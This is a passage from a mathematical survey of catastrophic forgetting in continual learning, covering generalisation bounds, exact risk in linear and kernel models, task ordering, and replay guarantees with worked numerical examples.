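Under a constant rate, the curvature term is about thirty times the generalisation gaps, so unlimited data would only lower their sum from 0.258 to 0.25. Under per-task decay, the curvature term is still eight times as large as the gaps. The gaps dominate only under continuous decay. But in every row, the alignment term could outweigh both other terms, and its value is known only after training.

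For small steps, the alignment term is approximately the forgetting itself. Suppose the two quadratic risks from earlier, $\frac12\theta^2$ and $\frac32(\theta-2)^2$, are training losses, and training on task 2 moves $\theta$ from $0$ to $2$ in tiny steps. The gradients $\theta$ and $3(\theta-2)$ have opposite signs throughout. Their products, weighted by the learning rate, add up to $-2$, so $-\bar G=2$, which is exactly the rise in the loss on task 1. Computing the alignment also requires old training data at every step, and anyone who has those data can measure the old training loss at the end. The bound therefore shows where along the path the forgetting happened, but it does not predict how much there will be.

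The bound helps to explain methods that control alignment during training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory changes each update so that its inner product with the gradient on every old task's stored examples is not negative. If the stored examples gave the exact old gradients, the alignment term could not raise the bound, and the old training losses could rise by no more than the curvature term. But learning can stall, as it does for the Ideal Continual Learner in the quadratic example. After the first small step on task 2, every further step towards $\theta=2$ would raise the loss on task 1.

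Fast-decaying learning rates have a similar drawback. Each step moves the parameters by at most $\eta L$, so under continuous decay, training on task 10 moves them by at most $c\,L\ln(10/9)$, or about 0.001 in the example. The loss on task 10 therefore falls by at most about 0.001, however long the learner trains on it. The limit on this fall is 0.075 under per-task decay and 10 under a constant rate. Continuous decay thus protects old tasks largely by preventing the model from learning new ones, and it gave the lowest accuracy of the three schedules in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

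### Two-layer networks on XOR tasks

The alignment can be calculated in advance for a specific network and specific data. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2025) studies a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, each of which squares its input. Training changes only the first layer and uses the whole training set at every step. The inputs have $d$ dimensions and form four clusters per task, centred at $\mu_+$, $-\mu_+$, $\mu_-$ and $-\mu_-$. The label is $+1$ for the first two clusters and $-1$ for the others, so, as with XOR, no straight boundary separates the labels. The directions $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are orthogonal to each other and to those of every other task. In any one direction, the noise is smaller than the distance from the origin to a cluster centre by a factor that is a power of $\log d$.

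With high probability, training on all $T$ tasks changes the training loss on task $i$ by at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\eta N\sqrt{T-i}}{d\sqrt n}+\frac{\eta N\sqrt{T-i}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)}+\frac{\eta^2N^2T^2}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of samples in each later task, $\mathrm{polylog}(d)$ is a power of $\log d$, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Up to logarithms, the theorem requires $\eta N$ to be about $d^2$, $n$ about $d^2T$, and $m$ at least $d^8T^4$. Under these conditions the bound goes to zero as $d$ grows, though only as fast as a power of $1/\log d$, and the training loss on every task goes to zero too.

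It may seem odd that more data for a later, unrelated task would protect an old one. In a very wide network, training on task $j$ changes the output for an input $x$ by $\eta N\,x^\top A_jx$, where

$$A_j=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n y_{j,k}\,x_{j,k}x_{j,k}^\top$$

and $y_{j,k}$ is the correct answer for the input $x_{j,k}$. The noise is equally strong for both answers, so with unlimited data its contributions cancel, leaving only the directions $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ of task $j$. These are orthogonal to the centres of the old task, whose outputs hardly change. With finite data the cancellation is imperfect, and the leftover noise affects inputs in every direction. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which gives the first term of the bound. The second term comes from noise in the inputs that survives even with unlimited later data, and the third from the network's finite width. Neither more data nor more neurons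 can remove forgetting alone.

In the wide limit, the changes from different tasks add up, so the order of the tasks does not matter, and joint training with the same total number of steps would give the same outputs. This setting is especially favourable for sequential learning. The required width is also far beyond any real network. For $d=100$ and two tasks, $d^8T^4$ is about $10^{17}$ neurons. Taheri and colleagues report that the same trends appear in much smaller networks.

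For fresh data, Taheri and colleagues add a bound on the old task's generalisation gap at the end. They drop the gap from when the task was learned, because a training loss near zero cannot be much above the population risk. For almost any data distribution and losses with $L=\beta=1$, the expected final gap is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\eta N}{n}\,e^{\eta N(T-i+1)/\sqrt m}.$$

The bound depends on the width $m$ because the most negative curvature of such a network is only about $1/\sqrt m$. With $\eta N=100$, ten tasks and $i=1$, the exponential factor is about 22,000 for 10,000 neurons, 2.7 for a million and 1.1 for 100 million. As the width grows, the factor approaches 1 and the bound takes the same form as the convex one. A refined version for the logistic loss replaces the number of later steps in the exponent with the sum of the training losses over those steps, so later tasks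 that the network learns quickly cause less amplification.

Taheri and colleagues also analyse a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w-w_{j-1}\|^2$ on moving away from the previous model. In the wide limit, the penalty has the same effect as a smaller learning rate. If $\eta\lambda=0.01$, 1,000 steps with the penalty are equivalent to 100 steps without it. In this setting, the penalty cannot give a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than training without it at a smaller learning rate.

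### A single pass through each task

A different approach bounds how far the model moves from old solutions. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, study a learner that sees each sample once, in random order, taking one step of size $\gamma$ on each. They define the error of a model $w$ on task $i$ as its squared distance $\|w-\hat w_i\|^2$ from $\hat w_i$, the model with the lowest training loss on that task. They define forgetting as the increase in this squared distance.

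Distance is a crude substitute for risk. In the quadratic example, the minima are 2 apart, so this measure gives a forgetting of 4 in either order for a learner that trains on each task to convergence. The risk actually rises by 2 if task 1 comes first and by 6 if task 2 comes first.

Suppose the curvature of every sample's loss is at least $\mu>0$. A known result then says that one pass over task $t$ shrinks the expected squared distance to $\hat w_t$ by a factor $(1-\gamma\mu)^n$, apart from a noise term. By this result, a continual learner has a better guarantee on a new task than a learner starting afresh exactly when its previous model is closer to $\hat w_t$ than the fresh starting point is. To get from $\hat w_t$ to an old solution $\hat w_i$, Cao and colleagues apply the inequality $\|a+b\|^2\le2\|a\|^2+2\|b\|^2$ twice, which gives the recursion

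$$\mathbb E\|w_t-\hat w_i\|^2\le q\,\mathbb E\|w_{t-1}-\hat w_i\|^2+(q+2)\|\hat w_t-\hat w_i\|^2+V,\qquad q=4(1-\gamma\mu)^n.$$

The propagation factor $q$ determines how strongly the effects of earlier tasks carry over, and $V$ comes from the noise in the gradient steps. With $\gamma\mu=0.001$, $q$ is about 1.5 for 1,000 samples, falls below 1 at about 1,386, and is about 0.03 for 5,000.

When $q<1$, repeating the recursion from task $i$ to task $T$ bounds the forgetting on task $i$ by

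$$(q+2)\sum_{j=i+1}^Tq^{T-j}\,\|\hat w_j-\hat w_i\|^2+\frac{V}{1-q}.$$

When $q$ is very small, only the distance to the last task matters. Without noise, the learner then ends almost exactly at $\hat w_T$, so true forgetting is close to $\|\hat w_T-\hat w_i\|^2$ and the bound is about twice that.

More data per task reduces $q$, but $V$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound eventually rises. This is consistent with the result for XOR tasks, where the number of steps stays fixed as the training set grows, whereas in a single pass each extra sample adds a step.

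The weights on the distances can guide the choice of task order. With six tasks, two of them similar and one of those two placed first, the bound is lowest when the similar pair gets the largest weight, because its distance is small. For $q<1$, this weight is proportional to $q^{6-j}$, where $j$ is the position of the second similar task, so it is largest when that task comes last. With $q=0.5$, squared distances of 0.1 for the similar pair and 1 for all other pairs, and no noise, the bound on average forgetting falls from 4.00 when the similar tasks are adjacent to 3.58 when they are first and last.

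For $q>1$ the advice is reversed: looking only at the distance terms, the similar tasks should be next to each other. The error left over from learning a task now carries forward with a growing factor, and bounding it brings the distances to earlier tasks into the weights. For $q=2$, apart from a common factor, the pair's weight is 46 when the tasks are adjacent and 1 when they are furthest apart. The same advice holds at any sample size in a second bound, for convex losses that may be flat.

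The training does not change at $q=1$. The pass shrinks the distance to the current solution at every sample size, and the 4 in $q$ comes only from using the inequality twice. Replacing the first 2 in the inequality with $1+\epsilon$, and the second with a larger number, would give $q=(1+\epsilon)^2(1-\gamma\mu)^n$. This is below 1 for any $n$ if $\epsilon$ is small enough, so the bound would then imply that the same learner should keep similar tasks apart. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the task order preferred when $q>1$ reflects their bound and not the algorithm, although placing similar tasks together did reduce forgetting in their experiments.

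The bound also fails when training barely changes the model. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the model stays at its starting point and forgets nothing, but $q$ rises to 4 and the weights in the bound grow exponentially with the number of tasks.

In both bounds, a larger distance between two tasks can only increase the guaranteed limit on forgetting. Actual forgetting does not always increase with distance. In 2021, Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that it was greatest for tasks of intermediate similarity, and the XOR tasks are very different but barely interfere. Cao and colleagues note that their bounds cannot capture such effects. Proving that forgetting falls as tasks move further apart would require an exact formula, or a lower bound to compare with the upper one.

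## Exact risk in linear and kernel models

In linear regression, the squared loss is a known quadratic function, and gradient descent converges to a point with an explicit formula. If the inputs also come from a known distribution, a theorist can calculate the expected risk at that point exactly. For a general network, a theorist usually knows only limits on the slope and curvature of the loss and has to assume the worst case within those limits at every step, so the result is only a bound.

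### Training as projection

Suppose a model with $p$ parameters predicts $w^\top x$ for an input $x$, and a task has $n<p$ training examples. If the examples are not redundant, infinitely many parameter vectors fit them exactly. These vectors form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, called the task's solution set. The gradient of the training loss is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never moves in a direction perpendicular to all of them. When gradient descent starts from the old parameters and reaches zero training error, it therefore projects them onto the new task's solution set, ending at the closest point in that set.

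In the earlier example with inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, the solution sets are the lines $w_1+w_2=2$ and $w_1=2$, and training once on each task takes the model to $(2,1)$. If the two tasks repeat, the model moves successively to $(1.5,0.5)$, $(2,0.5)$, $(1.75,0.25)$ and $(2,0.25)$. The error on task 1 halves with every repetition, and the model approaches the shared minimiser $(2,0)$.

### The distance recursion

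Lin and colleagues calculate the risk for tasks with different true parameters $w_1^*,w_2^*,\dots$. Every input has $p$ independent standard Gaussian entries, and the labels contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For such inputs, the excess risk of a model $w$ on task $i$ is exactly the squared distance $\|w-w_i^*\|^2$.

Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the $n$ directions that the training inputs of task $t$ span. Training replaces the model's component in these directions and leaves the rest alone:

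$$w_t=(I-\Pi)w_{t-1}+\Pi w_t^*+\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is the effect of the label noise and lies in the same $n$ directions. Subtracting the optimum of any task $i$ gives

$$w_t-w_i^*=(I-\Pi)(w_{t-1}-w_i^*)+\Pi(w_t^*-w_i^*)+\xi.$$

The first term is perpendicular to the other two, and the noise averages to zero, so the expected squared lengths simply add up. The inputs favour no direction, so their span captures an average share $n/p$ of the squared length of any vector chosen independently of them. With $r=1-n/p$, this gives

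$$\mathbb E\|w_t-w_i^*\|^2=r\,\mathbb E\|w_{t-1}-w_i^*\|^2+(1-r)\|w_t^*-w_i^*\|^2+\frac{n\sigma^2}{p-n-1}.$$

The last term is the expected squared length of $\xi$. Its value follows from a standard result on Gaussian matrices and requires $p\ge n+2$. The recursion agrees term by term with the lemma that Lin and colleagues use.

### Two tasks with 200 parameters

Starting from $w_0=0$ and applying the recursion twice gives the expected forgetting on task 1:

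$$\mathbb E F_2=(1-r)\big(\|w_2^*-w_1^*\|^2-r\|w_1^*\|^2\big)+\frac{rn\sigma^2}{p-n-1}.$$

If $p=200$ and $n=50$, then $r=0.75$. With no noise and a squared norm of 1 for both optima, the all-zero model has a risk of 1 on each task. Training on task 1 reduces the risk on that task to 0.75, because 50 examples determine only a quarter of the 200 directions.

| | Squared gap 0.4 | Squared gap 1.5 |
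|---|---|---|
| Risk on task 1 after task 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Risk on task 1 after task 2 | 0.6625 | 0.9375 |
| Forgetting | −0.0875 | +0.1875 |
| Average final risk on both tasks | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Joint gap on each task | 0.10 | 0.375 |

Forgetting is negative for the smaller gap because the model has not finished learning task 1. It is at a squared distance of 0.75 from that task's optimum, while the two optima are only 0.4 apart, so training on task 2 brings the model closer to both. Without noise, forgetting is negative whenever the squared gap between the optima is smaller than the current risk on task 1, here 0.75. Noise lowers this limit, to about 0.65 when $\sigma^2=0.1$.

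The joint solution lies halfway between the two optima, so each joint gap is a quarter of the squared distance between them. In both examples, the joint gap accounts for less than half of the final risk, because two training sets of 50 examples each cannot determine 200 parameters.

### Several tasks and their order

With more tasks, increasing the distance between two optima can reduce forgetting. Lin and colleagues give an example with four tasks, in which the first two become less similar to each other while all other distances stay the same. Their formula multiplies the squared gap between the first two optima by

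$$r(1-r)(r^2+r-1)$$

in the total forgetting. They describe this coefficient as negative, but it is negative only for $r<0.618$, which means fewer than about 2.6 parameters per sample.

At $r=0.5$, increasing this squared gap by 1 reduces total forgetting by 0.0625, but only because the model learns task 2 less well. The risk on task 2 just after learning it rises by 0.25, while the final risks on the first two tasks rise by 0.1875 in total. The average final risk in Lin and colleagues' formula always rises with the distance between any two optima.

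The same effect complicates their advice on task order. They prove that alternating between two task types minimises forgetting when there are four or six tasks, split equally between the types. The table shows four tasks with the same $p$ and $n$ as before, no noise, optima of squared norm 1, and a squared gap of 1 between types A and B.

| Order | Average risk just after learning | Average forgetting | Average final risk |
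|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 0.656 | 0.003 | 0.658 |
| A, B, A, B | 0.680 | −0.029 | 0.658 |

In this model, task order affects the final risk only through each task's total squared distance from all the others. That total is equal for every task here, so the final risk is the same. Alternation makes each task harder to learn by exactly as much as it reduces later losses. If one task differs from all the rest, the order affects the final risk. Placing that task first minimises final risk, but forgetting is lowest when it comes somewhere between second place and the middle of the sequence.

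### More parameters

The exact formulas also cover models with fewer parameters than samples. The solution to each task is then unique, so the final model depends only on the last training set. Forgetting on an old task equals the squared gap between its optimum and the last task's optimum. The next table keeps 50 samples per task, a squared gap of 1.5 and optima of squared norm 1, but adds noise with $\sigma^2=0.1$. In this setup, even the smallest model includes every feature that matters.

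| Parameters | Forgetting | Average final risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| 52 | 1.60 | 5.94 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The peak near $p=n$ is an example of double descent, in which risk rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data, then falls as the model grows further. At 52 parameters, the model fits the noise exactly, which requires very large parameter changes. Larger models spread the noise over more directions. Without noise, the model with 40 parameters would have a lower average final risk than the one with 200 (0.75 versus 0.89), even though it forgets eight times as much.

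At 1,000 parameters, forgetting is small mainly because training barely moves them from their initial values of zero. The additional features in this setting are irrelevant and only dilute the data.

Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, avoid this problem by using features that carry information. In their model, the labels depend on $d$ hidden quantities, and each of the $p$ observed features is a noisy mixture of them, so each extra feature provides more information about the same quantities. The second task keeps the labels but applies a random rotation to the inputs, which idealises a common benchmark that permutes the pixels of images. Relative to the all-zero model, and with high probability, the risk on the first task is at most

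$$72\sqrt{\frac dn}+\frac{18n}{p}\quad\text{before task 2, and}\quad 72\sqrt{\frac dn}+96\sqrt{\frac np}\quad\text{after it.}$$

Both bounds are small when $n$ is much larger than $d$ and $p$ is much larger than $n$. In high dimensions, a random rotation makes the important directions of the two tasks nearly perpendicular, so the tasks hardly interfere. An earlier version of this work, from 2023, bounded only the difference between the two risks, which left open whether the model had learned the first task at all. The new bounds settle that question, but their constants are large. For ten hidden quantities, reducing each of the two terms in the second bound to 0.5 takes about 207,000 samples and 7.6 billion features.

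### The worst case when tasks share a minimiser

Evron and colleagues study tasks with different inputs but a shared minimiser $w^*$, so every joint gap is zero. They make no assumption about how the inputs are distributed and look for the task sequence with the most forgetting. With $\Pi_t$ as the projection onto the span of task $t$'s inputs, each task changes the error by

$$w_t-w^*=(I-\Pi_t)(w_{t-1}-w^*),$$

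so the model never moves away from $w^*$. It may still forget, because a smaller total error can affect an old task's inputs more.

Suppose the solution sets of two tasks are lines that meet at an angle $\theta$, and the data are scaled so that the largest possible loss is 1. After one round of training on each task, the loss on the first is at most $\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$. This bound is zero if the lines coincide or are perpendicular, and greatest at 45 degrees, the angle in the example with inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. This matches experiments in which tasks of intermediate similarity caused the most forgetting. Between 45 and 90 degrees, forgetting provably falls as the tasks become less similar.

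Repetition changes which angle is worst. If training alternates between the two tasks for $k$ rounds in total, the average loss on both is at most

$$\tfrac12(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta.$$

The worst case is 0.125 after two rounds and 0.0094 after 20, when the angle that produces it has fallen to about 13 degrees. Nearly aligned tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each projection also corrects very little of the remaining error.

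After 20 rounds at an angle of 1 degree, the average loss is at most 0.00015, so the model fits both tasks almost perfectly, but its squared distance to their shared minimiser $w^*$ can still be 99% of its initial value. Earlier results on repeated projections mostly bound this distance, which can shrink arbitrarily slowly. Evron and colleagues instead bound the loss on the training inputs, which gives guarantees for all data. The remaining distance could still cause large errors on fresh inputs that point in other directions.

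If the learner sees each task only once, the worst order causes almost complete forgetting. Suppose the model starts on the solution line of the first task, and 100 later tasks each turn the solution line by a further 0.9 degrees. Each projection shortens the error by about 0.01%, but by the end the error is perpendicular to its original direction. The loss on the first task rises from 0 to 0.976, although a single model fits all 101 tasks perfectly. Evron and colleagues build their worst case on the same idea and place most of the tasks close to the first, so that average forgetting also approaches 1.

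Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle rules this out. For $T\ge3$ tasks and $k$ rounds in total, with more than $T$ full cycles, worst-case forgetting is provably between $T^2/(24ek)$ and $T^2/\sqrt k$. Another upper bound falls as $1/k$ but grows with the number of parameters. A later result improves the $T^2/\sqrt k$ bound to order $T^3/k$ for long sequences, still without depending on the number of parameters. This leaves a factor of about $T$ between the upper and lower bounds.

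### Random orders and stochastic gradient descent

Evron and colleagues originally bounded expected forgetting for tasks in random order by $9(p-\bar\rho)/k$, where $p$ is the number of parameters, $k$ is the number of training rounds, and $\bar\rho$ is the average rank of the tasks' data. The bound does not depend directly on the number of distinct tasks, but it is useless when $p$ is much larger than $k$.

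Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) removed this dependence in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* by showing that training on a whole task is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss. This loss is half the squared distance from the model to the task's solution set. Its gradient points directly away from the nearest solution, so one step with a learning rate of 1 lands on that solution.

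By Pythagoras' theorem, each projection reduces the squared distance to $w^*$ by the square of the step's length. If training starts at zero, the squared step lengths therefore sum to at most $\|w^*\|^2$. When each task is a fresh random draw, the expected loss on the next task, averaged over a sequence of $k$ tasks, is then at most of order $1/k$. However, forgetting depends on the final model, and the loss over all tasks can rise from one step to the next.

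Researchers closed this gap in about 14 months. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* proved a rate of $k^{-1/4}$ for the final model, and *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025) improved it to $k^{-1/2}$. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*, reached $k^{-3/4}$ and showed that their method could not give a much faster rate. They then reported a proof of the $1/k$ rate in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Google's Gemini Deep Think found a connection to functional analysis but gave an incomplete argument, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro used that connection to find an elementary proof.

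| Date | Guaranteed rate | Rounds to reach 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $k^{-1/4}$ | 100 million |
| July 2025 | $k^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 |
| April 2026 | $k^{-3/4}$ | about 460 |
| June 2026 | $k^{-1}$ | 100 |

No better power of $k$ is possible, because some sets of tasks cause forgetting of order $1/k$. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, give a simpler proof with an explicit constant. Their bound on expected forgetting in linear regression is

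$$\frac{10R^2\|w^*\|^2}{k},$$

where $R$ limits how much any task's data matrix can stretch a vector. With $R=\|w^*\|=1$, it guarantees a value of 0.01 after 1,000 rounds.

Their proof compares the model with copies that skip one of the first $t$ tasks. Because the tasks are independent draws, each copy has the same distribution as the model one task earlier. They use this to show that task $t$ reduces the expected squared distance to $w^*$ by at most a constant times $1/t$. By Pythagoras' theorem, this reduction equals the expected squared distance from the model to the solution set of the next task. The loss on a fresh task from the same distribution is therefore also of order $1/t$, and they then extend the bound to tasks already seen. For linear classification, where solution sets have flat faces and corners, Schliserman and Koren prove the same rate up to a factor of $\log^2 k$.

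Random order also helps when no task repeats. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* proves that expected forgetting after a random pass through $T$ tasks is at most of order $T^{-1/4}$. The 101 tasks with gradually turning solution lines would therefore cause much less forgetting in random order, provided the sequence is long enough.

*Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* (Yu, 2026) explains why going through linear equations in a fixed cycle converges faster than a random order when the equations are only weakly correlated. The Kaczmarz method, which dates from 1937, solves the equations by projecting onto one at a time, just as a learner does with one example per task.

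### Wide networks as linear models

A neural network is not linear in its parameters, but very wide networks can fit their training data with only tiny changes to each one. Near the starting point $w_0$, the output is then approximately

$$f(x;w)\approx f(x;w_0)+\phi(x)^\top(w-w_0),\qquad \phi(x)=\nabla_wf(x;w_0).$$

This is a linear model with the gradient $\phi(x)$ in place of the input. The inner product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for the other. The results on projections, including the rates for random orders, also apply here as long as the approximation holds. Lin and colleagues' exact formulas don't apply, because the gradients of a network are not Gaussian vectors with independent entries.

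An overlap matrix describes how much two tasks can interfere in this approximation. Let the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the gradients of the two training sets, and define $O=U_1^\top U_2$. The singular values of $O$ are the cosines of the angles between the two spans. Training on task 2 moves the parameters by $U_2a$ for some vector $a$. If the rows of $\Phi_1$ are the gradients for task 1, its outputs change by $\Phi_1U_1Oa$. A model that had fitted task 1 exactly then has a total squared error on that training set of at most

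$$\|\Phi_1\|^2\,\|O\|^2\,\|a\|^2.$$

If the spans are perpendicular, $O$ is zero and the model forgets nothing.

In 2021, Thang Doan and colleagues analysed forgetting using a matrix that measures the overlap between tasks, and concluded that more similar tasks lead to more forgetting. Evron and colleagues attribute this conclusion to a loose upper bound. Similar tasks have a large overlap, but if they share a minimiser, the parameters also move less between them. For two solution lines that meet at angle $\theta$, the squared overlap is $\cos^2\theta$ and the squared movement is at most $\sin^2\theta$.

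| Angle | Squared overlap | Largest squared movement | Largest loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A bound that uses only the overlap would allow a loss of 0.97 at 10 degrees, more than thirty times the true maximum. High overlap is dangerous when the tasks require different outputs for similar inputs, because the movement is then also large.

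Orthogonal gradient descent avoids interference by removing the part of each update that lies along the gradients of old examples. Mehdi Bennani and colleagues derived generalisation guarantees for this method in the kernel setting in 2020. A simple guarantee of this type follows from the Rademacher bound. Suppose all the tasks share a solution of norm at most $B$, the gradients have length at most 1, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1. Starting from zero, the method ends at the smallest parameter vector that fits all the training sets, so its norm is also at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk on a given old task is then at most

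$$\frac{2B}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $B=5$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 0.11, regardless of how many tasks follow. Ordinary training would add the loss on the old training set, and the overlap matrix helps to bound that loss. The guarantee requires a shared solution and, in general, one stored gradient for every old example.

### Several tasks in one prompt

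Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) derives the error of a simplified transformer, with a single linear attention layer, on a prompt that contains several linear regression tasks in sequence. Each prediction can use only the examples before it.

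This layer gives equal weight to every earlier example, whichever task it belongs to. For inputs with independent standard Gaussian entries, and with long prompts during both pretraining and use, its prediction after $t$ tasks is approximately that of a linear model with parameters

$$\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^tw_s^*.$$

This is the joint solution of the tasks so far, and its error on the latest task is the joint gap. More examples per task reduce the variance of the prediction but do not reduce this gap. If a second task has a squared gap of 1.5 from the first, the error on each is 0.375 however many examples the prompt contains.

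Li and colleagues define forgetting as the expected squared change in the prediction for an old task. This is never negative, so it can count an improvement as forgetting. Suppose tasks 2 and 3 have the same optimum, at a squared distance of 1 from that of task 1. Learning task 3 moves the average towards the optimum for task 2 and lowers the error on task 2 from 0.25 to 0.11, but their measure gives a forgetting of 0.03.

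### Trained deep networks

Lin and colleagues tested their predictions on a five-layer convolutional network with 200 training images per task. In each task, the network had to decide whether a handwritten digit belonged to a given set. With two tasks, forgetting fell as the sets overlapped more, and became negative when the sets were similar enough. With four tasks of two types, alternating the types gave the least forgetting in all three set-ups. These results support the formula's predictions about forgetting, but in the linear model an alternating order does not reduce the final risk.

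The recursion also suggests how to transfer knowledge to a new task. In the formula for the risk on task $t$, the distance to the optimum of an earlier task $i$ has weight $(1-r)r^{t-i}$, so more recent tasks affect the risk more. Lin and colleagues modified an existing method to give more weight to the more recent of two related old tasks. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.3%, and the effect of later training on earlier tasks changed from a loss of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of 0.13.

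The formulas do not predict these numbers because real images do not have independent Gaussian features and a network's gradients $\phi(x)$ change as it trains. When the gradients change, the network's solution sets are curved, and an update perpendicular to the old gradients can still change its outputs on old tasks. The linear approximation must also hold throughout the sequence, and it can fail if small parameter changes on each task add up. Taheri and colleagues' theorem for a two-layer network, for example, requires far more neurons than any real network has.

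The kernel approximation also leaves out feature learning. Its features are fixed before the first task, so the order of training cannot affect their quality. But Hess and colleagues found that a network trained on all the data together learned better features than a sequential learner that kept every feature it had learned.

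## What stored samples of old tasks add to the bounds

A learner that keeps some samples of an old task can test its current model on them. If it never trains on those samples, Hoeffding's inequality applies as it did for a fixed model. With 200 samples set aside, we can be 95% confident that the model's true error rate on the old task is at most 8.7 percentage points above its error rate on those samples, whatever the learner has trained on since. This bound holds without any assumption about how the tasks are related, so it doesn't include the unknown disagreement term in the PAC-Bayes bound.

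Samples used only for testing cannot prevent forgetting. In replay, the learner also trains on the stored samples (the buffer), so a low error on them may mean only that the model has memorised them. A bound for replay therefore has to limit how closely the model can fit those particular samples.

### Replay when the tasks share a minimiser

Peng and colleagues, who proposed the Ideal Continual Learner, also bound the risk of ordinary replay. The learner stores $s$ random samples from each old task and minimises

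$$\hat R_T(w)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\tilde R_t(w),$$

where $\tilde R_t$ is the average loss on the stored samples of task $t$. Suppose that the population risks share a minimiser, that no parameter vector is longer than $B$, and that the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. For a model with $p$ parameters, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R_t(w_T)-\min_wR_t(w)\big)\le\zeta(n)+(T-1)\,\zeta(s),\qquad \zeta(s)=c\,LB\sqrt{\frac{p\,\log s\,\log(pT/\delta)}{s}},$$

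where $c$ is a constant.

The proof uses a margin that holds for every model in the class at once, so it also covers a model trained on the stored samples. That model's total training loss is no higher than the shared minimiser's, so the margins limit how much its total risk can exceed the shared minimiser's. For the margins to hold for all $T$ tasks together, each may fail with probability only $\delta/T$, which puts $\log T$ inside the root. This growth is slow. With 1,000 parameters and $\delta=0.05$, going from one task to 1,000 makes each margin only 1.3 times as large.

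The argument uses the shared minimiser only in the last step. Without it, the same argument compares the trained model with the joint solution, and the bound must include the sum of the joint gaps.

A learner that keeps 200 of a task's 5,000 samples has a margin for that task about four times as large as with all 5,000. The bound is the same for any 200 samples, as long as the learner chooses them without looking at their content. Peng and colleagues note that elaborate methods of choosing representative samples do not necessarily beat random selection in practice.

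The theorem was meant to settle a dispute about overfitting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had warned that retraining on a small memory would harm generalisation, and later experiments gave conflicting results. The theorem settles the dispute only for small models, because the margin is small only when $s$ is much larger than $p\log p$.

### One predictor and transformed inputs

The 2026 recovery guarantees of Peng and colleagues replace the $1/\sqrt s$ rate with a faster one by assuming more about the tasks. One function $f^*$ gives the correct output for every task, apart from random noise in the labels. The inputs of each new task are a fixed but unknown transformation of earlier inputs:

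$$y_t=f^*(x_t)+\text{noise},\qquad x_t=g_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Rotated digits fit this description.

The learner has $n_t$ samples of task $t$, including the full training set for the current task. It gives each task a weight $w_t\ge0$, chosen without looking at the data, and minimises the weighted average of the squared training errors. Let $E_t$ be the excess risk on task $t$, which under squared loss is the expected squared distance between the learned function and $f^*$. With high probability,

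$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Tw_tE_t\le\frac AT\max_t\frac{w_t}{n_t}.$$

Up to logarithms, $A$ is the noise variance times the number of parameters, plus a term that depends on the spread of the inputs. The table applies the bound to ten tasks, with 200 stored samples for each of the nine old ones and 5,000 for the current one.

| Weights | Error that the theorem limits | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Average excess risk | $A/2{,}000$ |
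| Proportional to $n_t$ | Average excess risk, weighted by sample size | $A/6{,}800$ |
| All on one old task | Excess risk on that task | $A/200$ |

Weights proportional to $n_t$ give a bound of $A$ divided by the total number of available samples, which is the optimal rate. Equal weights reach the same rate, up to a constant, if the buffer keeps a fixed fraction of every task's data.

The second row has the best bound on average, but it gives each old task a weight of only 2.9%. Dividing the bound by that weight shows that the excess risk on a single old task could still be $A/200$. The theorem proves a benefit from other tasks' samples only on average, because no choice of weights gives an individual task a better guarantee than $A/n_t$. When a task's training set shrinks from 5,000 samples to 200, its guarantee therefore becomes 25 times looser, and it stays that loose however many tasks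 follow.

The average error can fall below $A/5{,}000$, even though all inputs are transformations of the same 5,000 original ones, because the inputs only have to be varied enough to determine $f^*$. The remaining error comes largely from noise in the labels, and each new task brings new labels.

The proof handles all the tasks in one step instead of $T$ separate ones, so the average bound no longer grows with $\log T$. The logarithm moves into a condition on the number of samples:

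$$n_t\ge\kappa^2\big(p\log T+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

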